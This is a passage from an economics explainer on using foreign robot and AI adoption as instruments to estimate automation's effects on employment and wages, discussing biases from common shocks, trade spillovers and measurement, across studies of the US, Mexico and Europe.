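| Growth in imports from Mexico | −0.03 | 0.31 |
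| Share of routine tasks | −0.24 | −0.01 |
| Share of tasks that could move abroad | −0.41 | −0.26 |
| Offshoring of parts and materials | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| Growth in total capital | 0.22 | −0.37 |
| Growth in IT capital | 0.23 | −0.17 |

Within manufacturing, the industries that faced the most Chinese competition tended to adopt fewer robots. Ignoring Chinese imports would therefore make robots look less harmful to jobs than they were. Across all industries, the correlation between robot adoption and Chinese competition is slightly positive, probably because both affected factories far more than shops or hospitals.

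Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that robot adoption was largely unrelated to the other trends, but the correlations alone are too imprecise to establish this. With 13 manufacturing industries, an estimate of −0.39 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.8 and +0.2.

They also added these changes as controls to the regional regressions. The table shows the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers in the European exposure measure. The last four rows each add one control to the main regression.

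| Controls | Employment rate (points) | Hourly wages |
|---|---|---|
| Region and population characteristics | −0.41 | −1.02% |
| The same, plus local manufacturing | −0.43 | −0.87% |
| The same, plus Chinese imports and routine jobs (main estimate) | −0.45 | −0.88% |
| Main estimate, plus total capital | −0.44 | −0.82% |
| Main estimate, plus IT capital | −0.45 | −0.85% |
| Main estimate, plus industry output | −0.48 | −0.90% |
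| Main estimate, plus industry employment trends from 1970 to 1990 | −0.41 | −0.82% |

The employment estimate stays between −0.41 and −0.48. It also changes little with controls for Mexican imports, offshoring, and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea.

A separate control for textiles, paper and printing does matter. These industries bought few robots and were losing jobs to imports and digital media. Without the control, the estimated employment loss is about 30% smaller, because places with few robots were losing jobs for other reasons.

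A shock to carmaking could bias the estimates more than a shock to any other industry. The car industry's share of local employment explains 67% of the variation in exposure across commuting zones, and the industry supplies between 50% and 90% of the weight in the main regressions. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore estimated the effect of robots in carmaking separately. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points (standard error 0.07) in carmaking and by 0.37 points (standard error 0.12) in other industries. A shock to the car industry alone can't explain the effect of robots in other industries.

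### What these controls cannot show

Controls account only for measured shocks. Worldwide overcapacity in carmaking, for example, could have led companies on both continents to close plants and to cut costs with robots, and none of the controls measures it directly. Rising output is evidence against this explanation, since value added in American carmaking, plastics and chemicals, and metal products grew by 2% to 4% a year between 1992 and 2007. But estimates that change little when controls are added are reassuring only if the unmeasured shocks resemble the measured ones.

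Total capital is also too broad a control to separate robots from the other automation that came with them. It includes automatic welding machines, which replace workers, along with trucks and ordinary presses, which mostly do not. If other automated machines spread through the same industries as robots, the estimate of −0.39 points for each American robot per thousand workers is better read as the combined effect of a robot and those machines.

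Controlling for industry output poses a different problem, because robots can raise output. The control removes from the estimate some of the jobs that robots create by making goods cheaper, which may be why the estimated loss grows to 0.48 points. A study also cannot control for every industry trend at once, because with 19 industries, a dozen industry-level controls would leave almost nothing to compare.

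### Ageing as the reason Europe adopted robots

Another defence is that the leading countries may have adopted so many robots for reasons specific to them, and less because of shocks they shared with the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Demographics and Automation* that a major reason was ageing, which causes a shortage of middle-aged production workers.

The study compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. The outcome was the yearly increase in robots per thousand industrial workers. The study measured ageing as the expected change, between 1990 and 2025, in the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. This ratio was expected to rise by 0.51 in Germany and 0.28 in the United States.

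A rise of 0.20 in the ratio was associated with 0.15 more robots per thousand workers each year, or about three more over the whole period. This accounts for roughly half the difference in robot adoption between Germany and the United States. Ageing alone explains about 35% of the variation across the 60 countries.

Causation could also run the other way, since a country with good factory jobs attracts young immigrants. The paper therefore uses birth rates from 1950 to 1984 as an instrument for ageing, because they were not a response to robot adoption in the 1990s. With this instrument, the estimated effect rises slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 does not predict later robot adoption, which is consistent with companies responding to current and future shortages.

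The evidence that ageing caused adoption is fairly strong. It explains why Germany bought more robots than the United States, but the instrument in "Robots and Jobs" depends on why carmakers bought more robots than textile mills. Three cases show how much ageing can help:

- Ageing adds the same number of robots per thousand workers to every industry. Each region's exposure then rises by the same amount, because its employment shares add up to one. The estimate does not change.
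- Ageing raises adoption by the same percentage in every industry. The instrument's covariances with home jobs and home adoption rise by that percentage too, so the bias stays the same.
- Ageing raises adoption more in some industries than in others. This creates new variation between industries, which can reduce the bias if American companies also adopt the resulting technology.

Using data on 58 countries, *Demographics and Automation* finds that ageing increased robot installations most in industries that relied on middle-aged workers and had many tasks that robots could do. Fast-ageing countries also exported more automation technology, so their shortages of middle-aged workers could have affected American factories.

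This reduces the bias from common shocks but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, common demand biased the instrumented estimate by 0.16, giving −0.34 when the true effect was −0.5. Suppose ageing adds a component to both foreign and home adoption. If that component varies across industries as much as technical progress does and is unrelated to demand, the bias falls to 0.2 / 2.25, or about 0.09, and the estimate becomes −0.41.

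A researcher could make better use of ageing by subtracting adoption in slow-ageing countries from adoption in fast-ageing ones in each industry. If a worldwide boom adds two robots per thousand car workers in both groups, and ageing adds three more in the fast-ageing group, the subtraction leaves only the three added by ageing. But the industries that respond most to ageing employ many middle-aged manual workers and may have been losing American jobs for other reasons.

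The American workforce aged, as did the workforces of the source countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that a rise of 0.10 in the ageing ratio made an American commuting zone about 6 percentage points more likely to have a robot integrator. A shortage of production workers on both continents is a common shock, and it would again make robots look worse for employment and better for wages than they are.

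### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and remote work in the AI era

Common shocks are a bigger problem for studies of generative AI, because several of them came at almost the same time as the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Technology companies in many countries hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Central banks in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023. Remote work changed where companies could hire. If these shocks cut jobs mainly in the industries that use AI most, they make AI look more harmful than it is.

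Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, began the main debate about these explanations. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations with high and low AI exposure scores. In the August 2026 revision, they find no widespread job loss, but a large gap among workers aged 22 to 25. By June 2026, employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that this gap arose because young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. They present these patterns as descriptive, not as causal estimates.

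In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute most of the gap to interest rates. They analysed 238 million American job postings and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising rates that March, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations were in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. The economists regard these sectors as especially sensitive to borrowing costs and uncertainty.

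By contrast, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates on average, using estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how employment in each occupation responds to rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to interest rates and has little AI exposure. The most exposed occupations also did worse than average among both the more and the less rate-sensitive jobs.

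Both sides cite a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet rely on its finding that interest rates have a larger effect on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But given the study's date, "easy to automate" need not mean exposed to generative AI. The direct comparison by occupation is more relevant, although it uses broad occupational groups and does not measure the sensitivity of young workers separately.

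The timing of the job losses is harder to interpret. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company and month, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, which fits the spread of AI better than the earlier decline in the raw figures does. They accept that other factors probably caused at least part of that earlier decline. In the August revision, however, these within-company estimates became more sensitive to how they set up the regression.

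Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. This is weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it may seem, because a fall in hiring takes years to have its full effect on the size of an age group. In an extreme example from Iscenko and Curto Millet, an occupation with equal numbers at every age stops hiring for a year and loses a quarter of its workers aged 22 to 25 without any layoffs.

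The same arithmetic applies to a smaller but lasting fall in hiring. Suppose everyone starts work at 22 and nobody quits. If hiring of young workers in exposed occupations fell by 21.5% relative to other occupations in April 2022 and never recovered, the gap since November 2022 would be about 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. A single fall in hiring before ChatGPT could therefore produce both reported figures. But many people start at 23 or 24 and others leave early, so the gap would probably have levelled off sooner. If the gap keeps widening well beyond mid-2026, a single fall in 2022 cannot fully explain it.

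A correction after pandemic hiring explains less of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that by November 2022, exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, and that they later fell below it. The gap also remains when technology companies and computer occupations are excluded. Comparisons within companies would not have settled this question, because a company may have overhired specifically in its exposed jobs.

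The effects of remote work are difficult to separate from those of AI because both suit jobs done on a computer. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, only two occupations suitable for remote work were in the least exposed fifth. The paper found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, which suggests remote work is not the only cause. But its examples of such jobs include bank tellers and travel agents, and online banking and booking sites had been replacing their work for years.

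Education may matter more. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for it, and some trends diverged before generative AI was widely used. Many workers in exposed jobs are graduates, so a weak market for graduates in several countries could look like an effect of AI.

Researchers in Denmark can observe AI adoption at the workplace. Iscenko and Curto Millet report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that early-career employment fell in Denmark too, but did not find that AI was driving the decline. A researcher with only exposure scores could have attributed the decline to AI.

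### A shock confined to one country

Foreign data can remove the effects of domestic shocks, such as a change in American tax law. Through 2021, companies could deduct research spending, including software developers' pay, from their taxable profits in the year they spent it. From 2022, they had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. Before the change, a start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' pay would have owed no tax on profits. In 2022, it could deduct only $100,000 of that pay, so it owed tax on $900,000.

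The loss of the immediate tax deduction for domestic research is unlikely to be the main cause of the employment gap. The gap continued to widen after Congress restored the deduction in 2025, and it remains when computer occupations are excluded. The tax change could still distort estimates for software jobs.

If the tax led American companies to replace developers with AI, an instrument based on Danish adoption would exclude that response.

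But the instrument does not automatically exclude the tax's effect on jobs. Software companies are among the heaviest users of AI in Denmark too, so the instrument assigns high exposure to American regions with many of them. The tax may have reduced employment in those regions. In the earlier numerical example, the home shock dropped out only because it was unrelated to technology across industries.

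Choosing a source country that avoided the shock does not solve this problem. Japan kept interest rates close to zero until 2024, but AI suits much the same industries there as in the United States. If higher American rates cut jobs in those industries, AI adoption in Japan would still predict the losses. A study can control for each region's employment in software and other research-heavy industries before 2022, and let the effect of that control change when the tax rule changes. It can also use a home country where the tax rule never changed.

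## When foreign automation affects home workers directly

Even without common shocks, an instrument violates narrow exclusion if robots in the source country change home jobs through trade or investment.

### The direction of each bias

As with any leakage, the bias equals the direct effect on home employment divided by the first-stage effect, so it has the same sign as the direct effect. The table gives the bias's sign for each channel when home robots reduce employment.

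| Channel | What happens when source-country firms automate | Direct effect on home jobs | Estimated harm from home robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import competition | Their goods get cheaper and home producers lose sales | Negative | Too large |
| Cheaper inputs | Home plants buy cheaper parts, cut prices and expand | Positive | Too small |
| Reshoring | They take back work that home plants did for them | Negative | Too large |
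| Multinational investment | They open plants in the home country, or home companies move work to automated plants abroad | Either | Either |
| Foreign demand | They expand and buy more home parts, and richer foreign consumers buy more home goods | Positive | Too small |

Foreign automation can affect one industry through several channels. If robots make Italian gearboxes cheaper, American gearbox plants lose orders, but American car plants that buy the gearboxes gain. "Robots and Jobs" uses data on 19 industries, in which both kinds of plant count as carmaking, so the direction of the bias depends on which effect is larger across the industry.

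The main estimate in that study is −0.45 / 1.15 = −0.39. If cheaper European imports caused 0.05 points of the fall in employment, the effect of American robots would be −0.40 / 1.15 = −0.35. If European robots had instead made parts cheaper and so raised employment by 0.05 points, it would be −0.50 / 1.15 = −0.43. Spillovers could explain the whole result only if European robots directly caused the entire 0.45-point fall.

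### American robots and Mexican jobs

Mexico is a good place to look for direct effects of foreign automation because its exports to the United States were worth roughly 30% of its GDP in 2015. Many of these exports come from maquiladoras, factories that import parts tariff-free, assemble them and export the products. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) estimates how American robots affected employment in 1,805 Mexican commuting zones between 1990 and 2015. It measures the direct effect of foreign robots, which other studies try to exclude.

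A zone's exposure to American robots is the sum, over all industries, of

For each industry, a zone's exposure to American robots is (share of the zone's workers in the industry's maquiladoras) × (American robots added × Mexican share) / (Mexico's maquiladora workers in the industry, in thousands).

The Mexican share is the industry's imports from Mexico as a fraction of its American output in 1992. Employment figures are from 1990. If American electronics plants add 10,000 robots and the Mexican share is 5%, the formula counts 500 of those robots as competing with Mexican workers. If Mexico has 100,000 maquiladora workers in electronics, that is 5 robots per thousand workers. A zone with 10% of its workers in those factories then has an exposure of 0.5.

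American companies might buy robots because Mexican workers have become scarce, so Faber needed an instrument too. His instrument used robots in nine European countries instead of American robots, and each American industry's reliance on imported inputs from any country instead of the Mexican share. He also measured exposure to robots in Mexico, with a separate instrument, and put both exposures in the same regression. He could separate their effects because maquiladoras were concentrated in certain places. Only 251 zones had any exposure to American robots, and the correlation between the two instruments was below 0.39.

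One more American robot per thousand workers lowered a Mexican zone's employment rate by 0.58 percentage points per decade, with a standard error of 0.14. In a zone with average exposure, the rate fell by 0.43 points over 25 years as a result. Faber calculates that this meant about 270,000 fewer Mexican jobs, or slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. This national estimate rests on the assumption that American robots did not also create jobs throughout Mexico, for instance by making goods cheaper. Robots in Mexico had no clear effect.

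Other results fit the explanation that American companies moved work home or stopped sending it to Mexico. The losses appeared only after 2000, when robot numbers rose quickly, and they mostly affected machine operators. Between 1970 and 1990, zones with high exposure did not lose jobs relative to others. Between 2004 and 2014, exports grew by an average of $8,200 per worker, but the increase was about $1,600 smaller in a zone with average exposure than in one with none.

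The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Faber's 2019 draft, *Robots and reshoring*, estimated the loss at 3.5 points and about 2 million jobs. It assumed that each industry's export work was spread across Mexico in the same way as the rest of its work, whereas the later version used records of where maquiladora workers were employed. This and other changes together cut the estimate by almost nine-tenths.

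Faber's instrument could violate the exclusion restriction, because robot adoption in Europe might directly reduce work in Mexico. He considers this unlikely to matter much, since 83% of Mexican exports went to the United States in 2000. He also tested whether exports to other countries fell in the most exposed industries, and found no statistically significant fall in his preferred regression. But that regression has only 28 observations, and its estimate is nearly two-thirds as large as the one for exports to the United States. The fall was statistically significant when he allowed each industry its own trend.

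A study that used American robot adoption as an instrument for Mexican adoption would have a much bigger problem, because it would count Mexican jobs lost to robots in American factories as jobs lost to robots in Mexican ones.

### Do robots bring work home?

Carbonero, Ernst and Weber (2020), in *Robots Worldwide*, also find that robots in rich countries reduce employment in emerging economies. For each industry in each emerging economy, they calculated the number of robots in the rich-country industries that buy its exports, weighted by the value of those exports. Between 2005 and 2014 this measure rose by about 12%, which they estimate reduced employment by 5.5%. (Their introduction gives 8%, but the paper's calculation yields 5.5%.) Robots also reduced offshoring, measured as the share of rich-country industries' inputs that came from emerging economies, by 1.3%.

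The ordinary regression shows almost no effect on employment, so the employment result depends heavily on the instrument. The instrument is an index of how evenly a country's robots are spread across 35 uses, such as welding and packaging. The researchers reason that robots spread more evenly as they become able to do more tasks. But the index has only one value for each country and year, so it may also reflect other national trends. The sample has only 103 country-industry pairs and leaves out China.

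Trade data suggest the opposite. *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2018) covers trade between 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 181 non-members from 1995 to 2015. A 10% increase in robots raised an industry's imports from the non-members by 6.1% and its exports to them by 11.8%. The instrument for robot use was the share of an industry's work that robots could do, multiplied by the country's initial income and the world stock of robots.

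Artuc and colleagues argue that robots make it cheaper to produce at home, but also lead companies to produce more and therefore buy more inputs. The second effect on imports was larger, so imports rose, mostly in parts and components. Suppliers in poorer countries gained orders, while producers of competing goods in those countries faced more imports. The study measured trade, not jobs, so its regressions do not show whether employment in the poorer countries rose.

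Foreign investment also increased with robot use at home. De Nicola, Tan and Tang (2026), in *Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments?*, combined robot counts with records of new foreign plants, offices and expansions in 65 countries from 2003 to 2021. In the ordinary regression, 1% more robots in a home industry was associated with 0.10% more investment abroad. About 70% of this came from more projects, and jobs per project did not change. With an instrument, the estimate rose to 0.84%. The extra investment went mainly into factories, with no clear change in sales or service offices. The researchers conclude that robots did not cause a wholesale return of production to home countries.

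Sharfaei and Chungcharoen, for their part, estimate that robots in developed countries did not affect employment in China.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a manufacturer buys $100 million of inputs, $20 million of them from abroad. After installing robots and expanding, it buys $150 million of inputs, $24 million of them from abroad. Its imports have risen by 20%, as Artuc and colleagues would predict. But the foreign share of its inputs has fallen from 20% to 16%, which Carbonero and colleagues would count as less offshoring.

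The investment data are also limited because they record new projects and expansions but not closures. If a company adopts robots, closes an old factory in Mexico and opens two in Vietnam, workers lose jobs in Mexico and gain them in Vietnam, but the data show only the new factories.

Results also differ by country. Faber reports that Artuc and colleagues found that more robots did not raise imports from developing countries when they looked at the United States alone. He also cites a separate study of Mexico by Erhan Artuc, Luc Christiaensen and Hernan Winkler, which found that American robots reduced exports and manufacturing jobs in the affected areas but not overall employment. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Mexico lost export work, but only weak evidence that production is generally returning to rich countries.

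The effect seems to depend on whose tasks the robots take over. *Robots, Offshoring and Welfare* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues) makes this distinction for the country that automates. In the paper's model, that country always gains if its robots replace work done abroad, but it can lose if they replace work done at home, because its exports become cheaper relative to its imports. For a trading partner, robots that replace its assembly workers destroy jobs directly. If the robots instead replace the automating country's own workers, the partner can buy cheaper goods, but its producers face stiffer competition.

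### Source countries that compete with home industry

If a source country sells the same finished goods as the home country, its robots probably reduce employment at home, and the instrument overstates the harm from home robots. If the source country mainly buys parts from the home country, the instrument probably understates that harm.

The gains that Bachmann and colleagues found in Slovenia, using western European robots as the instrument, may be an example of the second case. Slovenian plants supply parts to western carmakers. If those carmakers automated, expanded and ordered more parts, the study would have wrongly attributed the resulting jobs to Slovenian robots.

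Using countries that trade little with the home country helps more against spillovers than against any other threat to these instruments, because import competition, cheaper parts and foreign orders all shrink as trade shrinks. If one country has a tenth of another's trade with the home country and a tenth of its direct effect on home workers, it gives a smaller bias as long as its first-stage effect is more than a tenth as large as the other's.

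Artuc and colleagues' model supports this reasoning. They simulated a fall in robot prices with trade costs at their 2005 level, at zero and at twice the 2005 level. Removing trade costs considerably increased the effect of rich countries' robots on wages and living standards in poorer countries, and doubling them reduced it.

When no distant country predicts home adoption well enough, a researcher can measure the spillover separately, as Faber did. The regression then includes both home adoption and foreign robots weighted by how much each home industry trades with the source country. This works only if trade differs enough between industries, because otherwise the trade-weighted variable would be almost identical to the instrument.

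Controlling for actual imports from the source country is a poorer solution because it has the same problem as controlling for industry output. A home plant that automates may win back customers from foreign rivals, which would reduce those imports.

### Competition in third markets

Trade between two countries does not capture their competition for customers elsewhere, such as that between Korean and German carmakers in the United States. A better measure adds up all the markets in which a home industry sells:

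competition = sum over markets of (share of the home industry's sales made in that market) × (source country's share of that market).

Suppose a home industry makes 60% of its sales at home, where the source country has 1% of the market. It makes 30% in the United States, where the source country has 10%, and 10% in the rest of the world, where the source country has 5%. The home market adds 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 to the industry's competition from the source country, and the other two markets add 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.035. A measure based only on home imports from the source country would capture about a seventh of that competition.

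Antón and colleagues' argument for using South Korean robots in a study of Europe doesn't rule out a direct effect on European workers. Korean and European companies both sold cars, ships and electronics to the rest of the world, so robots in Korea could have reduced European companies' sales and employment.

Faber acknowledges the same possibility. European robots could make European goods cheaper in the United States, and American buyers might switch to them from Mexican goods. His regression would attribute the lost Mexican jobs to American robots, and he accepts that this may slightly overstate their effect. He already accounts for this kind of competition from China, because his control for Chinese imports includes imports into the United States, weighted by how much each American industry relied on Mexico.

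Third markets are also a concern with the instrument de Nicola and colleagues use. They instrument for a country's robots with the number of robots in the same industry in the five countries closest to it in income per person. They argue that robots in those five countries should not affect the first country's foreign investment, but companies in countries with similar incomes often compete. If German carmakers automate and expand, a French rival may open a cheaper plant in Morocco to keep up, even if it buys no robots. This would inflate the estimate, and might be one reason the instrumented figure is more than eight times the ordinary one.

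The researchers found that the instrument's values one to four years ahead do not predict current investment. This is evidence against anticipation and reverse causation, but it does not rule out an immediate response to rivals' robots.

### When foreign demand makes robots cheaper or better

Foreign automation can affect home jobs without violating the exclusion restriction, as long as it does so only by changing home adoption. Suppose French carmakers order thousands of welding robots. The robot manufacturer builds a larger factory, its costs fall, and it improves the design. American carmakers then buy more of the same robots, which changes American jobs.

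Suppose that for each additional robot abroad, shared technical progress adds 0.8 robots at home, and foreign orders add another 0.2 by lowering robot prices. If each home robot changes employment by −0.5 points, employment falls by 0.5 points. Dividing by the first-stage effect of 1.0 gives the correct effect, −0.5. If robot makers cannot expand quickly, foreign orders may instead raise prices and reduce home purchases by 0.2. Employment then falls by 0.3 points and the first-stage effect is 0.6, so the instrument is weaker, but the estimate is still −0.5 and therefore not biased.

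This channel is plausible because a few companies supply most of the world's robots. Leone (2024) calculates in *Global Robots* that four manufacturers (ABB, Fanuc, Kuka and Yaskawa) had about 54% of the world market in 2021, and that the ten largest had about 90%. An improvement that Kuka makes for a customer in France can soon reach its customers in dozens of other countries.

Prices may respond less than the concentration suggests. The robot accounts for only about a third of what a customer pays, and the rest goes on "integration services" that local branches have to provide, such as adapting the robot to a particular production line and installing it. If foreign demand made the robot 30% cheaper, the full price at home would fall by only about 10%. The number of local sellers also matters, and Leone estimates that one more seller in an average country leads to about 77 more robot installations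 a year. If success abroad allows a manufacturer to open a branch in the home country, any effect through the extra robots it sells there is also permitted.

The exclusion restriction fails if the foreign orders affect home jobs in some other way:

- The home country makes robots. French orders create jobs at Kuka in Germany whether or not German factories buy robots, so a study of Germany would understate the harm from German adoption.
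- The supplier improves other machines as well. Fanuc also makes controls for machine tools. If revenue from foreign robot sales pays for better controls, home factories may replace workers with machines that the robot data do not count.
- Robots improve but their number does not rise. A home factory may replace ten old robots with ten better ones and lay off workers. The recorded change in adoption is zero, so the study overstates the effect of each additional robot.
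- Cheaper robots reach home companies' competitors. If Chinese factories buy them too and take customers from home producers, the job losses do not come from home adoption.

A change in foreign adoption can also affect robot suppliers and the prices of ordinary goods. In Leone's simulation of a 5% EU tax on robots, some sellers left the EU market and the rest raised their margins, which made the tax's effects about 20% larger. European goods became more expensive, which left households outside the EU worse off. A researcher who used this tax-driven fall in European adoption as an instrument for American adoption would also pick up the effects of higher European prices on American jobs.

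## Foreign exposure as an instrument in studies of AI

AI can't be counted in units the way the IFR counts robots, so economists who use foreign exposure to study AI usually measure adoption as the share of firms that use it. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) otherwise follows Acemoglu and Restrepo's design closely. The study covers 722 American commuting zones from 2010 to 2021 and uses AI adoption in the EU as an instrument for American adoption.

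It includes five technologies: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses without a driver. The data stop in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so the results do not cover the recent spread of generative AI.

### European AI adoption and American jobs

The American adoption rates come from the 2021 Annual Business Survey, which the Census Bureau helps to run. For each of 47 industries, Huang takes the share of firms using each technology and averages the five shares. The highest average is 6%, in data processing and hosting, followed by computer systems design and publishing. Some manufacturing industries, such as machinery and plastics, also rank high. The paper assumes that no firm used AI in 2010, so the 2021 rate is also the increase since 2010. A zone's exposure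 is then

US exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's employment in 2010) × (US adoption rate in 2021),

and the instrument is

EU exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's employment in 1990) × (EU adoption rate in 2021).

The European rates come from the EU's survey of technology use in enterprises, which has only 27 industries. The survey covers a slightly different list of technologies, including text mining and software that automates office routines. Huang counts a firm as an adopter if it uses at least one technology on the list.

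Huang lags only the employment shares, which are from 1990. Computers and communications technology spread mainly from the late 1990s, so these shares should not reflect earlier digital technology or the expectation of AI. The European adoption rates are from the same year as the American ones, so a shock to both economies in 2020 or 2021 could affect the instrument. The results are similar when the analysis ends in 2019, which makes the pandemic a less likely explanation for them.

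Huang chose the EU partly because adoption data by industry are scarce, and notes that figures for other large adopters, such as China, are hard to obtain. Europe also ranks high on the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness. Neither reason concerns the EU's economic distance from the United States, and the EU is one of America's largest trading and investment partners.

In the first stage, each additional percentage point of EU exposure predicts an additional 0.075 percentage points of US exposure. The coefficient is small partly because the two surveys measure adoption differently. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the employment rate for each additional percentage point of US exposure, with standard errors in brackets. The last column repeats the regression for the years before AI spread.

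| Year of the shares in the instrument | F-statistic | Change in employment, 2010–2021 | Change in employment, 1980–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 58 | −7.5 (3.1) | +2.2 (4.7) |
| 1995 | 53 | −5.7 (3.0) | −1.2 (5.4) |
| Average of 1990–1995 | 57 | −8.4 (3.1) | +0.7 (5.1) |

With the 1990 shares, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the employment rate by 0.976 percentage points relative to other zones. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 points. Annual wages fell by 2.34%, but this result is significant only at the 10% level, and the fall in hourly wages is not significant even at that level.

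The last column reports a falsification test. If the zones with high AI exposure had already been losing jobs for decades, exposure would also predict losses before 2010, but it does not. The standard errors are large, but the test still rules out a thirty-year decline at the 2010–2021 pace, which would have totaled about −20. The test is less informative about a decline that began in the 2000s, because gains in the same zones in the 1980s and 1990s could have offset it.

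The losses fell mainly on manufacturing and low-skill services, on people without a college degree, and on workers under 26 or over 45. Huang points out that earlier waves of automation and import competition had similar effects. AI may displace the same kinds of workers, but the instrument could also capture the continuing effects of those earlier changes, although the regressions control for robots, Chinese imports and routine jobs.

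Huang also considers whether American technology centres such as Silicon Valley influence AI adoption worldwide, which would undermine the European data. Leaving out the most exposed 1% of zones changes the estimate from −7.5 to −9.0, so the result does not depend on a few technology centres. But leaving them out does not remove their influence on Europe, because the calculation for every remaining zone uses the same European adoption rates.

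### The size of the estimate

The estimated losses come from very small differences in adoption. One standard deviation of exposure is only 0.13 percentage points (0.976 divided by 7.5), or 1.3 firms per thousand. One more adopting firm per thousand therefore lowers a zone's employment rate by about 0.75 points relative to other zones.

If 70% of working-age people have jobs and firms are of average size, one firm in a thousand employs 0.07% of the working-age population. The estimated loss is more than ten times that. Huang averages the adoption rates of five technologies, so a firm that uses only one counts as a fifth of an adopter, and firms that adopt AI tend to be larger than others. These facts explain part of the gap, but even five firms in a thousand, each twice the average size, would employ only 0.7% of the working-age population. They would have to lay off everyone to produce the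 estimated loss directly.

Some jobs could have disappeared at competitors or local shops, as with robots, but the size of the estimate suggests that AI exposure also reflects other changes in the industries that adopted AI.

Executives report much smaller effects, although for a later period and mostly for newer technology. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Such answers would not include jobs lost at competitors.

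Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Huang uses a model to estimate national effects from local ones. In this model, firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI and can then do some tasks more cheaply. One more adopting firm per thousand changes the national employment rate by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, and wages by between −0.8% and +1.0%. The sign depends on how much AI reduces the cost of the tasks it takes over. The effects are negative if the savings are small, because the loss of tasks then outweighs the extra demand from lower prices and higher incomes.

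The main version assumes savings of 27% and gives a gain of 0.14 points. The 27% is the average from two generative AI experiments, one on writing and one on customer service, although the regional data cover earlier technology. The regional estimates alone therefore do not show whether AI raised or lowered national employment.

The model also has the local estimates' problem of size, because Huang chooses its parameters to reproduce those estimates. In the main version, one more adopting firm per thousand raises national output by 5.45%. At that rate, one more per hundred would raise it by more than half.

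### Domestic data and multinational companies

A shift-share instrument for AI can use domestic data. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2024), Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues study American commuting zones between 2000 and 2020 and also find that AI exposure reduced employment. They measure exposure by the growth of jobs in AI-related professions, and their instrument combines AI adoption by industry with local industry employment. Huang presents being able to use European data as an advantage over their approach, which suggests that their instrument relies on American adoption. If so, an American software boom that raised both AI adoption and jobs could still bias their estimates.

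The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but they are not independent confirmations. Both compare the same regions over an overlapping period and depend on which industries those regions had, so an industry trend unrelated to AI could affect both results.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) take a different approach in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, following companies across borders using 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They treat a company as an adopter when its job advertisements involve generative AI. They combine an instrument with an event study, which tracks outcomes before and after adoption. The foreign affiliates of adopting companies reduced the junior share of their workforce relative to comparable affiliates elsewhere.

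According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at companies that adopted AI rose by 6.7%, junior employment fell by 3%, and the junior share fell by 1.9 percentage points. The rise in senior jobs accounts for about two-thirds of the change in the ratio of senior to junior workers. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also find tentative signs of modest growth in total employment, whereas Huang found losses across regions. Both findings can be true, because adopting companies can grow at the expense of competitors.

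Job advertisements have a weakness as a measure of adoption. A company that advertises for experienced AI engineers counts as an adopter, and hiring them raises its senior employment by definition. Looking at affiliates reduces this problem if the advertisements come from one country and the employment figures from another.

However, ownership links affiliates closely to their parent companies, and economists choose distant source countries partly to avoid such links. A parent's adoption of AI is a valid instrument for an affiliate's only if the parent does not change the affiliate's workforce for other reasons at the same time. A company that introduces AI may also centralise entry-level hiring or move experienced staff abroad. Comparing its affiliates with those of other companies would not remove the effect of such a reorganisation.

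Pre-existing trends can also distort comparisons between whole countries. *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock* uses an instrument to study AI and national unemployment, but a placebo test in the paper suggests that unemployment in the more exposed countries was already following a different path before 2018.

### Exposure scores that are the same everywhere

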